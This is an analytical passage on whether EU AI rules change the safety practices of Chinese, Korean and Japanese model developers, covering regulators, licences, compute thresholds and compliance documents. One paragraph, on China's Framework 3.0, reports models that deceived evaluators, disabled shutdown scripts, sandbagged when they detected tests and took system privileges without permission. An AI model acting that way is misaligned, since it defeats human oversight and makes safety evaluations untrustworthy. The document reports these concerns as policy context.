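AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that the Italian warnings were in place by 30 April 2026. The result is slightly absurd, because one Italian authority negotiated the wording of a chatbot's banners while an order from another barred the chatbot from processing Italians' data at all.

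### DeepSeek in Korea

DeepSeek responded very differently to South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Within days of the commission's first inquiry, it conceded that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. It suspended downloads of the app on 15 February 2025 and had named a local representative by the end of the month.

The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or asking their permission, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The data included the full text of prompts, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek also trained on what users typed without letting them refuse, and it had no safeguards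 for children under 14. The commission told it to establish a legal basis for the transfers, delete the prompts it had sent and publish a privacy policy in Korean.

By then DeepSeek had already begun letting users opt out of training, on 17 March, and stopped sending prompts to the cloud company, on 10 April. It had also added age checks and repaired security flaws. Another change was to delete a privacy policy clause about collecting users' keyboard patterns and rhythms. DeepSeek said it had written the clause while still designing the service and had never collected this data in any country, so by its own account the deletion changed only the policy's wording.

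Downloads of DeepSeek's app resumed in Korea on 28 April. Korean users had gained a working opt-out and an end to the prompt transfers, which are changes in practice as well as on paper. But most of the traceable changes applied only in Korea. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek put its new undertakings in a supplement for Korean users, and in January 2026 Christakis and Raj wrote that the European version still had no training opt-out. The security repairs probably reached all users, since leaving known holes in the same app elsewhere would be odd. None of the Korean demands required DeepSeek to test or retrain its model. At the relaunch, the commission had not yet verified that the old prompts had been deleted.

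Christakis and Raj suggest several reasons for the contrast with Europe. The Korean commission had a record of tough enforcement, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case involving the payments company Kakao Pay. Korea may also have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country. Neglecting Europe apparently did the company little commercial harm, since its worldwide downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release. But DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out, so some of what looks like strategy may have been a small team overwhelmed by a dozen regulators at once.

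These cases concerned privacy and consumer protection, and neither regulator asked whether the model could help with a cyberattack. They are evidence of how DeepSeek treats foreign authorities, but they indicate only by analogy how it would respond if the AI Office demanded safety tests.

### Tencent's licence

Tencent has avoided foreign rules through its licence terms. Its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model released on 3 December 2024, "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Tencent used the same wording in January 2025 for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which generates three-dimensional objects (Tencent, 2025), and on 28 September 2025 for the image model Hunyuan Image 3.0. The latest of these licences is now more than a year old, so the company's 2026 releases may have different terms.

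People in the excluded places have no legal permission to use these models, though no technical barrier stops them. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for users of image and video models, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use HunyuanVideo at all, or publish the results on YouTube. The clause may also shift obligations under the AI Act from the developer to other companies. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for that market anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider.

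We can only infer Tencent's motive. The AI Act alone cannot explain the list, because the wording predates the EU's duties for model makers by eight months and the UK has no equivalent law. All three places have strict data-protection laws, which may be the common factor.

The licence is mixed evidence for the sceptical view. It fits the prediction that a rule will change a contract but not the model's weights. But if European compliance were only cheap paperwork, Tencent could have done it and kept three rich markets. Its withdrawal suggests that its lawyers expected compliance to cost more, or thought the legal risk too high for a model it was giving away. Tencent later launched a hosted version of Hunyuan 3D for customers worldwide, and a hosted service is easier to adapt to local law than a download.

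Other Chinese developers have moved to less restrictive licences. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 Qwen models to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3, but both released their main 2025 models under standard licences that allow almost any use (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Those licences exclude no territory, so Tencent's approach is not typical of Chinese open-weight releases.

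### Paperwork that later changes practice

Defenders of foreign rules have a good reply, which is that writing a safety framework may require a company to hire someone who understands the risks. That person asks for test results and keeps records that a court or regulator can later demand. A published promise also creates liability, since a company that breaks it can be accused of deceiving its customers.

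Research on employment supports part of the reply. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management. Workplaces that made specific people responsible for the goal, through staff, committees or plans, saw the broadest gains, and their training also worked better. The kind of structure that Edelman considered symbolic could evidently have an effect if it made someone responsible for the goal.

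Privacy law offers a closer parallel. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews with privacy officers in five countries, found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where the law was relatively open-ended and privacy officers had real influence. In France and Spain, where the rules were more prescriptive, companies leaned towards compliance procedures. Big companies have also changed their systems under European pressure. Meta introduced consent mechanisms and retained less data, as Mei and Broyde note, though it also localised European users' data, a separate arrangement for one market. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added clearer notices within weeks and gave users everywhere a way to opt out of training.

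The reply is therefore right about some companies, but it is less convincing for a developer that buys its compliance from outside. DeepSeek's European representative works in Vienna and its Italian lawyers work in Milan, and neither is likely to take part when engineers in Hangzhou decide whether a model is ready. Korea's rule is stricter, because a foreign company with a local business unit must use that unit as its representative. DeepSeek did promise AGCM that it would hold workshops on Italian consumer law for the relevant teams, which could be a modest start. Liability also has limits. AGCM can fine DeepSeek up to €10 million for breaking its commitments, but a missing banner is much easier to prove than a hallucination rate, which nobody was required to measure.

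### Signs of separate paperwork

If this view is right, developers should publish documents close to foreign deadlines and in the foreign regulator's format. Many of these documents will exist only in English or on a page for European customers, with no equivalent for users at home. Developers will hire lawyers and representatives abroad sooner than they hire people to test models. More licences may exclude the EU now that the AI Office can impose fines.

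If foreign rules produce only separate paperwork, an outside tester who compares model versions from before and after August 2025 should find that safety improved no more at developers with European customers than at those without. This comparison works best for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because the law requires only documents for models below that threshold.

Companies that follow a testing policy without acting on the results will be the hardest to identify, because they will have real test results to show. Their release decisions are better evidence. If a developer reports evaluations for model after model, and no result ever delays a launch, narrows access or leads to retraining, either its models have all been safe or the tests don't affect its decisions. Outsiders can start to tell which by running harder tests on the same models. A single case of a developer withholding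 weights worldwide because of a test it first ran to comply with EU rules would count heavily against the sceptical view.

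## The case that home governments and market pressures decide

A Chinese company must complete a security assessment and a filing at home before it can lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public. The EU's AI Office has no comparable power to approve models in advance. People who hold the third view use differences like this one to argue that developers respond first to the government that licenses, funds or buys from them, and then to their customers and the capabilities of their own newest model. If they are right, a Korean or Chinese developer that tests more carefully in 2026 than it did in 2024 would probably have done so without the AI Act.

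### Pressures closer than Brussels

Besides regulating AI developers, governments in the region fund, supply or part-own them. In August 2025 Korea chose five teams, including Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, to build national AI models with state-supplied chips and data, and it eliminates teams in rounds. Naver lost its place in January 2026 after a dispute over its use of a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The dispute was about originality rather than safety, but losing state support probably worries a Korean company more than a letter from the EU's AI Office would. Japan's industry ministry has subsidised training compute for companies including Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. In China the state part-owns DeepSeek, as Graylin noted.

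Customers can also ask for safety work, and their regulators may require them to. Chinese financial regulators are drafting guidelines under which a bank's risk committee would have to approve high-risk uses of AI, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*. A bank under that rule will want test results from its AI supplier. Z.ai earned most of its 2025 revenue from installations on clients' own systems, so such a demand could have mattered more to it that year than anything in Article 55.

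New AI capabilities also put pressure on regulators, and Chinese agencies have responded without waiting for European rules. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned of its security risks on 5 February. The national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security issued a manual a week later, according to *AI Safety in China #26* from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. China's main AI standards body then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely.

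### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's law, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest of the home rules to the AI Act. Under Article 32, a company whose AI system used more training compute than a set threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

The decree that took effect with the Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. By the usual rule of thumb, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach it. Under the decree, a system is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and threatens broad and serious harm to life, physical safety or basic rights. Officials said at the time that they knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all three conditions. Korea's binding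 rules on severe risks therefore probably applied to no Korean developer when they took effect.

The rest of the Act mostly concerns how companies use AI. "High-impact" AI means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Companies that supply or use these systems must manage the risks, explain results where technically possible, keep records and have people supervise the systems. A separate article requires labels on AI-generated content. Neither set of duties requires companies to check whether a language model could help someone build a weapon.

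The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a company for neglecting its Article 32 duties only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so Korean developers have faced no immediate financial penalty under the law throughout 2026.

Korean specialists nonetheless describe Korean law as the one that matters. In *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026), published the day after the EU's new enforcement powers began, the law professor Choi Kyung-jin predicted little immediate effect, because Korean companies had been working on the same issues for some time. Park Jung-ho, an executive at a Korean AI company, expected the burden to grow for companies going abroad. Both can be right, since most Korean developers sell mainly at home. But they mostly discussed labelling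 and risk categories, and said little about dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025 and brought it fully into force that September. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy, and it tells companies to cooperate with that policy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as working through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. The government can investigate a harmful use of AI and advise the company responsible. The law sets no compute threshold and does not require companies to test a model before release.

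Companies that sell to ministries, such as NEC and Fujitsu, have good reason to follow official advice whether or not they risk a fine. The effect of such advice is hard to measure because there is little public evidence of it.

### China's binding rules on content

China's binding rules are strictest about the content a model produces for the public. Measures in force since August 2023 require a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

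A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national one, required developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. They also had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them had to pass. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard listed 31 risks, including challenges to the political system, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It also recommended that developers watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

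To pass such an assessment, a developer has to do alignment work, teaching the model to refuse some questions without refusing too many and then measuring the result. The same staff could apply the same methods to questions about pathogens, but the filing process sets no target for these. The measures also don't cover services offered only outside China.

Labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video both visibly and in the file's metadata. The emphasis on controlling information goes back to China's early rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment study identified it as a central goal of all three.

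Under a newer rule on AI companions, from 15 July 2026 providers may not offer minors a virtual partner and must intervene when a user is at high risk, for instance of suicide, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Regulators had dropped an earlier demand that a human take over such conversations. IAPP reports that the compliance requirements led some major platforms to suspend their role-play characters pending review. Taking a popular feature offline is a much bigger concession than the Italian banners DeepSeek agreed to, and is good evidence that home law can change a product.

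### China's guidance on severe risks

Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts the country's policies from binding regulations to voluntary standards, and most of what China has written about catastrophes and loss of control is at the voluntary end. The main text on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the standards body that also drafted the OpenClaw guide. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the first version, from September 2024, already included frontier risks. In the Carnegie Endowment's reading, version 2.0, released a year later, covered open-source models and catastrophic risks more fully.

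TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much blunter. It warns that models may acquire system privileges without permission, deceive evaluators and conceal what they can do. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script or, after detecting a test, performed worse on purpose. It also warns that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves, and that people can strip the safety mechanisms from an open-weight model, whose developer cannot repair every copy. It still includes warnings about illegal content.

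The framework is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise AI products. TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which also handles filings. A developer that needs the agency's goodwill for its next launch may therefore treat the framework as almost mandatory, which would be a stronger incentive than the Korean fine. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because such pressure rarely leaves a public record.

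Officials admit that the testing is incomplete. They want companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks, but one official, Wang Zhiwei, conceded that China still lacks regular professional testing of safeguards, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A state-backed institute added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, but Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark. The institute usually publishes results without naming the models.

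Some binding rules are more relevant to severe risks, though they don't mention them. Measures issued in April 2026 require companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before work begins, which could give someone inside a developer the authority to stop a model. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's top court has taken a fault-based approach to software, so harm alone does not make a provider liable, but official commentary adds that developers owe a greater duty of care when their systems are more autonomous. A developer of agents could then use its test records as a defence in court. By contrast, the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law creates no binding duties for developers (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*), and a general AI law has been on the legislative plan for two years without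 an official draft (Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*).

The main weakness of the third view is that home governments regulate content more strictly than severe risks. If home governments decide what developers do, Chinese developers should be very good at refusing political questions, but they have faced less formal pressure to test for biological weapons. Korea's duty on severe risks starts at a compute level that few developers reach, and Japan has no such duty. For a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the EU's Article 55 may be the only binding requirement anywhere to test for severe risks. To explain such testing without EU rules, defenders of the home-government view have to rely on informal pressure, customers or the developers' own alarm.

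### China's draft export controls

Beijing may also decide which models leave the country. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final list takes effect. The draft covers transfers of the underlying technology and the installation of restricted models abroad. It does not restrict access through apps, websites and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

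Under the draft, a large model would need a licence if it meets any one of three criteria: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) applies these criteria to specific models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. All three are largely exempt because their developers have released open versions, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 does not get this exemption. A company could therefore need permission to install a private copy of a model for one German client, but not to leave an already published model online for everyone.

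The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Those entries address severe risks, and the commerce ministry named misuse as one of its reasons. But other entries protect state secrets and industrial advantage. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned exports include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence or core government work.

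The controls will make release decisions harder to interpret. If Alibaba keeps its next model's weights private, it might be doing what officials asked. Reuters reported in July that authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. An analyst on Trivium China's podcast that month said the government was weighing competitiveness, cybersecurity and control against one another.

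The Chinese government may even be one reason Chinese companies obey EU law. In August 2026 it released a plan to get its technology companies, including AI laboratories, to comply with the laws of the countries where they operate. Trivium China's hosts discussed the plan in a later episode and connected it to a series of foreign penalties, including a €550 million EU fine for the shopping site AliExpress. If a Chinese laboratory appoints a European representative next year, it may be following instructions from the Chinese government.

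### What the home rules took from Europe

Supporters of the Brussels effect can reply that some of these home rules are copied from European ones. Korea is their best example. The table compares three provisions of the Korean Act, as they stood when it took effect, with their European counterparts.

| Subject | Korea | EU | Borrowed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | Listed "high-impact" fields; risk management, explanation, records, human supervision | Listed "high-risk" uses; similar duties, plus a conformity assessment before sale | The method and most duties, but not the compulsory pre-sale assessment |
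| Most powerful AI | 10^26 operations and two further conditions; assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | Presumed at 10^25 operations; state-of-the-art evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports, security | Compute as a trigger, but not the level or the testing methods |
| AI-generated content | Advance notice to users, labels on output, clear marking of deepfakes | Notice to people using chatbots, machine-readable marks, disclosure of deepfakes | Most of it |

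Korea also left out the EU's list of banned practices, its large fines, and the copyright and training-data documents it requires from model makers. The 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. California adopted it in SB 53, and it now appears in China's draft export controls.

The reply is therefore fairly strong for labels and sensitive uses, but weak for severe risks, where Korea kept the idea of a threshold and dropped the tests. Korea may copy more, since Choi thinks the government could consult the EU's detailed criteria when it revises its rules on deepfakes and high-impact AI. Korea's labelling duties began six months before the EU's, and its high-impact duties almost two years before the postponed European rules. If a Korean company changed how it screens job applicants in 2026, it was not obeying a European high-risk duty, because none yet applied.

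The reply works less well for Japan and China. Japan chose a law without penalties when it could have copied the European model. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 history, China's early rules on algorithms and synthetic media came from the Communist Party's own long-standing worries about online content, which officials, academics, journalists and company researchers turned into regulation. China did borrow from Europe in data protection, as Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out, but it mostly did not do so for its AI rules.

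### Why dates cannot identify the cause

It is hard to isolate the effect of the EU's duties by comparing what developers did before and after August 2025, when the duties began, because much else happened around then. Companies signed safety pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Chinese companies made their own commitments, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered early the next year. Japan's Act, China's labelling rules and Framework 2.0 all arrived in September 2025, and Korea's Act and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. Models also went from answering questions to operating computers over this period.

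The dates of the safety measures reported in autumn 2026 fit every explanation equally well. In September and October, Concordia AI (2026) reported on Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. These reports came out within three months of the EU gaining the power to fine, but also around the time of Framework 3.0 and the draft export controls, when the Chinese government was already worried about AI-assisted hacking.

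A better design compares the change at developers exposed to EU rules with the change at similar developers that are not. Let E be the effect of EU rules, H the effect of home rules and C the effect of new capabilities and everything else that reaches both groups. Then

(E + H + C) − (H + C) = E

The subtraction works only if H and C are the same for both groups, and they often won't be. Companies that sell in Europe tend to be larger and have stronger models, so C is probably bigger for them and the comparison would overstate the effect of EU rules. Spillovers cause the opposite error. If Alibaba makes Qwen safer for European customers and a Tokyo company builds on Qwen, the Tokyo company's model may improve too, which would shrink the difference between the groups even though the EU rule worked. With nineteen developers, of which perhaps a handful have substantial European sales, no statistical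 method will fix these problems, though the comparison can still expose a large effect.

### Comparisons that help

Comparing developers from one country helps because they face the same home laws. Comparing products within one company is better, because staff and culture also stay the same. Tencent's licences for some models exclude the EU. If European rules drive its safety work, Tencent probably tests those models less than the ones it offers to Europeans. Language models and image generators pose different dangers, so the comparison should cover only one type of model.

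The wording of a developer's safety framework can also suggest which regulator it was written for. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Many frameworks cover the first three, so a Korean framework that also has a chapter on manipulation, defined as the Code defines it, was probably written with EU regulators in mind. A framework organised around TC260's categories suggests Chinese regulators instead. But even an explicit citation only identifies the intended reader, and a lawyer can add one after the engineers have finished. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, because a Chinese company may have political reasons not to credit a foreign regulator.

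Changes that developers made before any home rule required them are more informative. Naver published the first version of its safety framework in June 2024, six months before the Korean parliament passed the AI Basic Act, so a domestic legal duty can't have been the cause. But this doesn't show that EU rules were the cause, because Naver had signed the Seoul pledge a month earlier and a Korean law was already widely expected.

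The best evidence of European influence is a practice that only European law requires. Korean law does not ask for a public summary of training content, so a Korean developer that publishes one in the EU's format is almost certainly responding to the AI Act, though only by producing a document. For testing, the sign to look for is still a jump in dangerous-capability evaluations once a developer's models pass 10^25 operations. Neither Korean nor Californian law could explain such a jump below 10^26.

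## Which developers have accepted or avoided foreign obligations

Outsiders who want to check whether testing increases sharply above 10^25 training operations need to know which models have passed that threshold. Developers seldom publish their training compute, but many publish a model's size and the amount of training data, which are enough for a rough estimate.

### Which models the European threshold catches

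The rule of thumb from the AI Act's thresholds can be written as

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to adjust the parameters afterwards. Only active parameters count, meaning the ones a model uses for a given token.

DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Its successor, V4-Pro, is much closer to the threshold. DeepSeek's technical documentation (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro, and Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026), a post by a data-labelling company, puts its pre-training data at 33 trillion tokens.

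| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23 billion | 100 trillion, if the company's figure is in tokens | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 21 billion | – | Reaches 10^25 at 79 trillion tokens |
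| Alibaba Qwen3.8 | 95 billion | – | Reaches 10^25 at 17.5 trillion tokens |

The computing used for V4-Pro's pre-training falls 3% short of the threshold, but later training and the generation of synthetic data also count. According to Kili Technology, DeepSeek trained specialist models separately, then distilled ten of them into one model by training it to imitate their outputs. This work very likely took at least 3% as much computing as pre-training, so V4-Pro is probably a systemic-risk model, though DeepSeek could dispute how much of the specialists' training counts toward V4-Pro's total.

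The estimate for M3 is less certain. MiniMax gives the active parameters on the model's download page, but says on its product page only that pre-training data grew to "100T+", without a unit. M3 is over the threshold if the unit is tokens and it was trained on all of them, but its pre-training stayed under if it used fewer than about 72 trillion tokens.

Qwen3.8 is the most likely of the six models to exceed the threshold. Judging by its name, it has 95 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after 17.5 trillion training tokens, not many more than DeepSeek used for V3. If it was trained on as much data as V4-Pro, its training compute would reach 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Tencent (2026) gives 21 billion active parameters for Hy3, so pre-training alone would cross the threshold only with an enormous amount of data.

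No parameter count corresponds to the threshold of 10^25 operations, though some Chinese commentary uses one as a shortcut. In Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying equates the threshold with about 70 billion parameters and concludes that frontier models of that size have the full systemic-risk duties. A model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and its pre-training falls just short, while M3 may exceed the threshold with 23 billion active parameters. A company that relied on the shortcut could spend money on unnecessary compliance or overlook duties that apply to it.

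Staying just under 10^25 also offers little protection, because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the criteria include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the number of registered users. V4-Pro would be an obvious candidate on the first two.

Japanese and Korean developers mostly build smaller models, so few if any of them are likely to be near the systemic-risk threshold, which a model with 30 billion active parameters would reach only after training on about 56 trillion tokens. But a 7-billion-parameter model passes the lower threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations after 2.4 trillion tokens. Any of these companies that offers such a model in Europe probably has to document it, but does not have to test it for severe risks.

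### Signatures on the two European codes

No Japanese, Korean or Chinese company was among the 21 full signatories to the Code of Practice on the European Commission's list in September 2026. The American company Meta was also absent. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Asian developer had done the same, though this option was open to any that took safety seriously but disliked the copyright terms.

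It is unclear whether MiniMax has signed the Code. In its training-content summary for M3, dated 22 July, the company ticked "Yes" when asked whether it had. Seven weeks later, the Commission's list included neither MiniMax nor Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., which is listed in the summary as the model's provider. The Commission warns that new signatories may not appear immediately, but whoever filled in the form may also have misunderstood the question. Until the list changes, it is safer to count MiniMax as a non-signatory.

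A separate code on marking AI-generated content has one section for companies that provide generative AI systems and another for organisations that use them. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, just before the marking duties began, according to the European Commission (2026). NTT and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed both sections, and the Japanese advertising group Dentsu signed the section for users. None of the seven Chinese or six Korean model developers is on the list of signatories.

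NTT is therefore the only one of the nineteen developers on either list. It sells IT services across Europe, which is a more likely reason for its signature than its small language model, tsuzumi. This is consistent with the idea that companies follow European rules where they have European customers. But marking an image as artificial doesn't affect whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so the signature is not evidence of safety work.

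Zhang argues that Chinese developers are absent because they face risks from both Beijing and Europe. If they sign the marking code and promote their open-weight models in Europe, Beijing may move sooner to restrict the export of those weights. If they don't sign, they face case-by-case scrutiny in Europe and lose their say in how the rules develop.

This is plausible for a company deciding how hard to push its models in Europe, but it doesn't explain much about the marking code. Labelling generated video doesn't move weights out of China, and Chinese law has required similar labels since September 2025, so developers had already done some of the technical work. They may simply have had little reason to sign. The marking duty falls on providers of AI systems, such as chatbots or image generators, so a laboratory that only publishes weights may not have it. For developers that run such services,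 signing brings extra attention from a regulator without changing the underlying duty.

### Training-content summaries

A company can refuse to sign the Code and still do what the Act requires. The blogger Maynard, who tracked these documents in July 2026, warns against assuming that a company that signed has also published a training-content summary, or the reverse. The summary is easier to check because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one, including those that qualify for the open-source exemption.

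*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that more than six months after the European Commission issued its template for public summaries of training content, many major providers had released updated models but none of them had published a summary. By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including fines, researchers had found 39 summaries, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). MiniMax's was the only Chinese one, and the post listed DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the notable Chinese companies without a summary.

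By early December the count had reached 80 summaries, including ones from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab, part of a research centre at Trinity College Dublin, separately grades each summary's transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

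| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | C+ | C |
| Hy3 | Tencent | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The Chinese and American summaries are both mediocre. Tencent's and MiniMax's score slightly higher than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code. DeepSeek's is among the weakest the lab has graded, and only Midjourney's and one of Microsoft's score lower.

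The lab lists no summary from Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or any Japanese or Korean developer. Its list of 46 models with missing summaries also includes none from any Japanese, Korean or Chinese company, so the lab has probably not yet assessed whether these developers' models need one. The lack of a listed summary therefore doesn't establish a breach. Maynard did search for a standard summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and found none on the company's official site. Providers of some older models also have until August 2027 to publish a summary, so the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to work out which deadline applies to each model.

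MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) illustrates what the duty produces. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. It names the company's web crawler and says the crawler obeys websites' instructions not to collect their content. MiniMax did not train M3 on users' conversations with the model, but it did use data from its other products. It used keyword rules, classifiers and comparison with known files to remove illegal material.

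MiniMax's answers are vague where the template calls for specifics. The company names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and it lists categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of the most important websites it crawled. AI Accountability Lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) marks the document down for both. Providers are also supposed to complete the form before a model goes on the European market, but MiniMax gives 1 June as M3's market date and 22 July as the date of the document.

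MiniMax's form is a compliance artefact in the strict sense, and its most important limitation for safety is its design. Even a perfect summary would leave out dangerous-capability results, because the form has no field for them. It also wouldn't settle whether M3 passed 10^25 operations, because the top bracket for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", is far too low.

MiniMax says on its *Transparency* page that it publishes the summary to support customers who want to deploy its models in the EU or serve users there. If that is right, the rule influenced MiniMax partly through its customers, as the theory of the Brussels effect predicts, although the result was the paperwork that the sceptics expect.

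### Representatives in the EU

MiniMax also names a representative in the EU, Prighter GmbH, which provides this service to several companies. The Act does not require a public register of representatives, so the best place to look is usually the training-content summary, which has a field for the representative. There is no known summary for the Japanese and Korean developers, or for Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

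DeepSeek's technical documentation for V4, published in April 2026, names no EU representative. The Vienna firm that DeepSeek appointed in 2025 represents it under data-protection law, which is a separate role. Whether the omission matters depends on the estimate of V4-Pro's compute. DeepSeek releases V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, so the company could claim the open-source exemption and need no representative, but only if V4-Pro is below the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek also sells access to the model, which weakens that claim.

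In the same document, DeepSeek borrows from a code it has not signed. It calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model", which is the Act's term, and the document's headings closely follow the documentation form in the Code's transparency chapter, including the entries for intended uses and required hardware. DeepSeek evidently wrote the document with European law in mind, several months before anyone could fine it. However, the document has no section on safety testing.

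Representatives help with enforcement if regulators use them. Christakis and Raj regard the equivalent duty in data-protection law as an important enforcement tool. Without a representative, a German or Greek official has to pursue a company in Hangzhou that may not answer. The duty helps more with documents and deadlines than with testing.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission had not disclosed which Asian companies were included, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections*.

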